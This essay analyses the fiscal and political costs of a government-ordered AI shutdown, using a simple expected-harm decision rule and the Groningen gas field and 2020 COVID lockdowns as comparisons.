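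Such doubts cost a government more when its debt is short-term, because it must refinance sooner at the new interest rate. In an IMF simulation, a 2-percentage-point rise in short-term rates increased debt within a year by 1.1% of GDP in the mildest case and by 5.4% in the worst. The worst case combined high debt, mostly short-term loans and lenders who feared they might not be repaid. The United States has come to rely more on short-term debt over the past decade, and it was already running a deficit of 7 to 8% of GDP without such a shock.

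### What could make the loss smaller

A short halt would cost much less than a year without AI. If systems stopped for a month and customers then came back, AI companies might lose about a twelfth of their yearly sales, and South Korea's chipmakers could keep working on existing orders. A partial halt would also cost less. If the halted systems accounted for a fifth of AI-derived revenue, s in South Korea would be only 2 to 3%. But share prices depend on expected profits over many years, so revenue from taxes on shares could fall much further than a one-month halt would justify if investors thought it was the first of several.

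Companies could also hire people to do the work AI had been doing. At the tax rates that Dynan and colleagues used, the federal government would break even if the new wages went to well-paid workers and came to 58% of the lost AI profits. The Yale figure already subtracts lost wage taxes, so the taxes on these new wages should not also be subtracted from the American estimate of 3%. Hiring would take months, and some of the people who used to do the work would have retired or changed careers.

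New jobs doing the work AI had done would help South Korea much less. Its chipmakers' profits come largely from sales to foreign data centres, and if those closed, many of the jobs would be in the countries that had used the AI. South Korea would also lose much of its export income, but a weaker won would help it sell more cars and ships, a way to adjust that Iraq lacked.

Central banks could cut interest rates, as the IMF recommends if an AI crash reduces spending. Lower rates would make government borrowing cheaper and help companies that had lost sales. Central banks could also buy government bonds if private lenders were reluctant to. The United States and South Korea borrow mainly in their own currencies, so they would not run out of money to repay those debts.

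Rate cuts work best when people are spending too little. A shutdown would also reduce what companies can produce, so prices could rise while the economy shrank. If AI did only a small part of the work, production would fall only a little, and a central bank could support the budget much as it would in an ordinary crash. In a country that relied on AI for most of its output, money created by the central bank would mostly push up prices, because there would be far fewer goods and services to buy.

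## Why a government might refuse a shutdown

A government that shut down AI would feel the loss within weeks, and everyone would know who had ordered it. The catastrophe it wanted to prevent might never have happened, or might have come ten years later under another president. Even a leader who cares about the public could find it hard to accept a certain loss now for an uncertain gain later, and one who cares mostly about the next election would find it harder.

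A government would get little credit for a successful shutdown, because a shutdown that prevents a disaster looks the same as an unnecessary one. Nobody can identify the people whose lives it saved, but chip workers who lose their bonuses and investors who lose their savings know who they are and can organise.

The pressure to refuse a shutdown grows as a state spends more of its AI income on salaries and services. The United States could probably borrow to cover its loss, but a state that got 60% of its revenue from AI would lose more than half its income in the first year. Its leaders would know they were about to miss payroll, even if they doubted that AI was dangerous.

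This argument holds only if leaders care more about revenue than about the danger from AI and cannot borrow enough to cover the loss. They may also overestimate the political risk, since estimates of how much a revenue collapse raises a government's risk of falling range from almost nothing to a doubling. And an AI catastrophe, unlike a budget crisis, could kill the leaders and their families too.

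### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI with income from oil. They expect advanced AI to need huge amounts of capital and to be controlled by a few companies and states. Governments now build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, governments would lose that reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine named this the intelligence curse after the "resource curse", economists' term for the poor record of many resource-rich countries.

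They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate tax supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. South Korea expects corporate tax to bring in about a quarter of its total revenue in 2027, which is much closer to Norway's oil share than to the OECD average. But its chipmakers need skilled engineers, so the government still has good reason to pay for schools. A high share of corporate tax is therefore a poor indicator of the curse unless the companies paying it no longer need workers.

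Drago and Laine explain how a government might come to depend on income from AI. The further claim that it would then refuse to shut AI down despite the danger is not theirs, but their reasoning gives it some support. People win concessions from a government because it needs their taxes, work or votes, or fears a revolt. If it no longer needed their taxes or work, they would have less power to demand a shutdown.

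Governments that depend on the same kind of income can behave very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think a credible threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to spend more on their people.

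### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of a shutdown with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Shut down when:

p × H > C

- p is the probability of a catastrophe if AI keeps running.
- H is the harm the catastrophe would do.
- C is the cost of the shutdown.

Suppose the shutdown costs 5% of output a year for three years, so C is 0.15 years of GDP. C already includes the government's lost tax revenue, so adding it separately would count it twice. If the catastrophe would do harm worth ten years of GDP, the shutdown is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.15 ÷ 10, or 1.5%.

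Ten years of GDP is far too low an estimate of the loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about 140 years of GDP, and a risk of about 0.1% would justify the shutdown.

Now suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next twenty years, and the official in charge expects to leave office in four. If the official cares only about what happens before then, only a fifth of H counts, and p has to reach 0.15 ÷ 2, or 7.5%, before the official would order a shutdown. For any risk between 1.5% and 7.5%, a shutdown would benefit the country, but the official would not order it.

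### Dependence, false alarms and smaller halts

The rule above assumes that a shutdown removes all of the danger. If it removes only a share r, the threshold becomes:

threshold = C ÷ (r × H)

The table uses invented values for C and r, and keeps H at ten years of GDP.

| | C (years of GDP) | Share of danger removed (r) | Threshold if all of H counts | Threshold if a fifth counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
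| Basic case | 0.15 | 100% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Other countries keep their AI running | 0.15 | 50% | 3% | 15% |
| Economy depends heavily on AI | 0.60 | 100% | 6% | 30% |
| Government expects to lose credibility | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| One-month halt | 0.01 | 30% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Dependence on AI raises the threshold because a shutdown would halt more of the economy. Dependence may also grow alongside the evidence of danger. If p rises from 1% to 5% while growing dependence raises the threshold from 1.5% to 6%, a government following the rule would never shut AI down. An early shutdown would disrupt less of the economy, but the evidence is also weakest then.

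False alarms raise the threshold by making each shutdown more politically damaging. If a government halts AI and nothing happens, people will be less willing to believe the next warning. That loss of credibility is counted in the table as 0.1 years of GDP. The government should expect to lose credibility even when the danger was real, because voters can't tell a successful shutdown from a false alarm.

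A short or partial halt removes less of the danger, but it also does less harm, so a smaller risk can justify it. A government that can turn AI back on also risks less if the halt proves to be a mistake. But a month's halt may only postpone a catastrophe by a month, unless researchers use the time to find out how large the danger is or to reduce it.

### The Groningen gas field

The Dutch government had to choose between revenue from the Groningen gas field and the safety of the people living above it. The field, in the north of the Netherlands, earned the state about €363 billion over sixty years, according to the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen's *Groningers before Gas* (2023). Extracting the gas also caused earthquakes, which were shallow and did more damage than their magnitude would suggest.

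In August 2012 the strongest earthquake yet, at magnitude 3.6, struck near the village of Huizinge. The following January the mining regulator warned that stronger earthquakes could kill people, and advised the government to reduce output as quickly as was realistic. Instead, output rose to 54 billion cubic metres in 2013. The committee called this a record, although the field had produced nearly 80 billion a year in the 1970s, according to NewsBase's *Dutch Senate clears law on Groningen's permanent closure*. In mid-2013 the company that sold the gas told the economics ministry that it could still hold back sales that year, but civil servants told it to carry on.

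Gas brought the Dutch state €15.3 billion in 2013, about 5% of public revenue. When the economics minister, Henk Kamp, proposed capping the Groningen field's output at 40 billion cubic metres for 2014, the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, insisted on more and wrote to him that even a gradual reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget". They settled on 42.5 billion. The extra 2.5 billion cubic metres would have been worth only about €0.7 billion, or roughly 0.2% of public revenue, even if all of the state's 2013 gas income had come from Groningen. The winter was then so mild that the seller had to search for enough buyers to reach the cap, and Kamp stressed to the seller how much the budget needed the money.

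In public, the government mostly defended its output by saying that homes and hospitals needed the gas. This was partly true, because Dutch boilers could not burn ordinary gas from elsewhere. But the ministry had learned in November 2012 that the country could convert 20 billion cubic metres of other gas a year for these boilers by adding nitrogen, and its civil servants did not tell Kamp. In 2016 the finance ministry put off building a €500 million nitrogen plant that would have allowed deeper cuts. Shell, which owned half of the company producing the gas, opposed cuts because it feared that once the government accepted that producing less gas was safer, no level of production above zero would count as safe enough.

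Local authorities and residents' groups had more success in court. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court overturned the government's production plan and set a lower limit. In 2017 another court ordered prosecutors to investigate the gas producer, after which its owners, Shell and ExxonMobil, no longer wanted to be responsible for the consequences. Another strong earthquake struck in January 2018, and within three months the government decided to end production by 2030, a date it later brought forward.

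By then the state had much less to lose, because its gas income had fallen to €3.2 billion in 2017. Output had more than halved since 2013, and gas had become cheaper. The committee of inquiry found that the smaller income and a healthier economy made the decision easier. The economics minister could also tell his colleagues that stopping sooner might save money on repairs and strengthening houses.

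In February 2023 the committee concluded that the state had systematically ignored the interests of Groningen's people and that money had dominated its decisions. Normal production ended that October. The government restarted the field for two days during a cold spell in January 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Senate votes to end gas drilling in Groningen this year* (2024). In April the Senate voted to close the field permanently.

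This is strong evidence that a government can put revenue ahead of a known danger even when the revenue is only about 5% of its income. But revenue only delayed the decision to stop. The government kept output at or below 2.8 billion cubic metres in the year to October 2023, even though Russia's war in Ukraine had made gas unusually expensive. The earthquakes damaged houses in a rural province far from the ministers who set the output, while an AI catastrophe could harm the ministers themselves. On the other hand, the harm in Groningen was easier to prove, because people could show a judge the cracks in their walls.

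In *The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement*, Garicano (2026) thinks the government gave in to a small group at everyone else's expense. He values the remaining gas at about €200 billion, enough to pay every resident of the province €150,000 and still have €110 billion left. He does not subtract the cost of producing the gas or repairing the houses, but the state could have paid very large costs and still made a profit. He mainly criticizes the closure, and his argument is compatible with the committee's view that the state should have cut output in 2013.

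By August 2026 the state had sealed 70 of the 300 wells with cement. Garicano says this serves only to stop a later government from reopening them. The Netherlands was then approaching winter with unusually little gas in storage, partly because of the Hormuz blockade, according to GIC's *Groningse gasputten toch openhouden als noodvoorraad?* (2026). The political party JA21 wanted to keep part of the field as an emergency reserve. Regional authorities objected that keeping the wells ready would require some production and break the promise to close the field, according to Groningen.nieuws.nl's *Groningen en Noord-Drenthe vragen JA21 af te zien van initiatiefwet over gaswinning* (2026). A government gives up less with a halt it can reverse, but the people in danger have less reason to trust it.

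### The lockdowns of 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments around the world closed shops, schools and restaurants to slow COVID-19. World output fell by about 3% that year. Britain's fell by about 10%, and its government paid most of the wages of millions of people whose workplaces had closed. Public borrowing reached about 15% of GDP in Britain and the United States. Interest rates were close to zero, and central banks bought much of the new debt with money they created.

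The decision rule helps explain why leaders accepted such a cost. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Britain if nobody did anything to stop the virus. The British government usually values each death prevented at roughly £2 million, so this would have been a loss of about £1 trillion, or 45% of a year's GDP. A lockdown that prevented half those deaths would have been worth 23% of GDP.

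By the same rule, a 4.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that does harm worth ten years of GDP is just as bad, since 0.045 × 10 is also 0.45. But politicians would probably not treat the two alike, because in 2020 the deaths had already begun, while the AI catastrophe would probably never happen.

The lockdown orders also did less economic damage than the total losses suggest, because many people were already staying at home. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared nearby American businesses under different local rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and they attributed only 7 to the legal restrictions. Most AI customers, however, would probably keep using AI until the government made them stop. Nearly all of the loss from a shutdown would then come from the order itself, and voters would have good reason to blame the government.

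Saudi Arabia also let the oil price fall in 1985 and 2014, accepting lower income in the hope of earning more later. Its choices show that a government with large savings can look beyond the next budget. They are weaker evidence that such a government would give up money for safety. A king who does not face elections can also wait longer than most leaders.

### Would an AI shutdown have the same support?

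In 2020 people could see the danger of Covid, because television showed overcrowded hospitals in northern Italy before most other countries had locked down. In Groningen, the regulator's written warning in 2013 did not reduce output that year, but the 2018 earthquake led to a decision within months. A government would probably find it much easier to shut AI down after an accident that killed many people than based on laboratory tests and expert estimates. But the first serious AI accident could be the catastrophe that a shutdown was meant to prevent.

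How much a government could borrow after a shutdown would depend on the country. The United States and South Korea could borrow heavily, as rich countries did in 2020, though at higher interest rates. A state whose main source of revenue was AI would have to persuade lenders who knew that revenue was gone.

Governments first said the Covid lockdowns would last weeks, and later that they would last until people could be vaccinated. Opposition grew as the restrictions continued. A government could also set an end to an AI halt by saying in advance which safety tests the systems had to pass. But if nobody knew how to make the systems safe, the government could only guess when the halt would end.

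Another advantage of the lockdowns was that most countries closed at about the same time, so a government that shut its restaurants did not lose their customers to rivals abroad. If only one country halted AI, its companies could lose customers to foreign systems, and the danger from those systems would remain.

### Public revenue in the 2026 debate

Foreign competition was President Trump's main stated reason for opposing a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said critics were warning of things that would not happen. He described himself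 as the only guardrail AI needed (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*, 2026).

No prominent opponent of slowing AI appears to have cited lost public revenue as a reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest when he said that the world could escape its debts only through growth, but he was not arguing against a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* (2026) examined whether AI could supply that growth and the resulting tax revenue. A government that counts on AI to control its debt has a financial reason to keep AI running.

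California's politicians have also spoken openly about their dependence on revenue from AI. In January 2026, Governor Newsom credited AI with most or all of a projected $42 billion windfall over three years, according to Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI*. Nobody quoted in the article used that windfall as an argument against regulating AI.

Several writers on public finance made points that weaken the case for refusing a shutdown to protect revenue, at least for Washington. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) argued that the AI boom benefits from favourable tax rules and contributes little in return. In *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, Riedl (2026) thought AI unlikely to fix the deficit. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, also raised the risk that AI could reduce revenue by replacing workers. If that happened,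 a finance ministry might even have a reason to want AI slowed down.

Others disputed how much the economy would suffer. Yglesias argued in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the people and materials now going into AI would go to other uses. The research firm Capital Economics expected a fall in AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). But its forecast assumed that demand for AI services would stay strong, and a shutdown would take those services off the market.

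Politicians may also care about revenue without saying so. While the Dutch government talked publicly about keeping homes warm, its finance minister was writing to a colleague about the budget. Trump could be hiding a similar concern behind his argument about China, but AI brings the federal government so little money that there is no particular reason to suspect it. South Korea and California have more revenue at stake, but neither can decide on its own whether most of the world's largest AI systems keep running.
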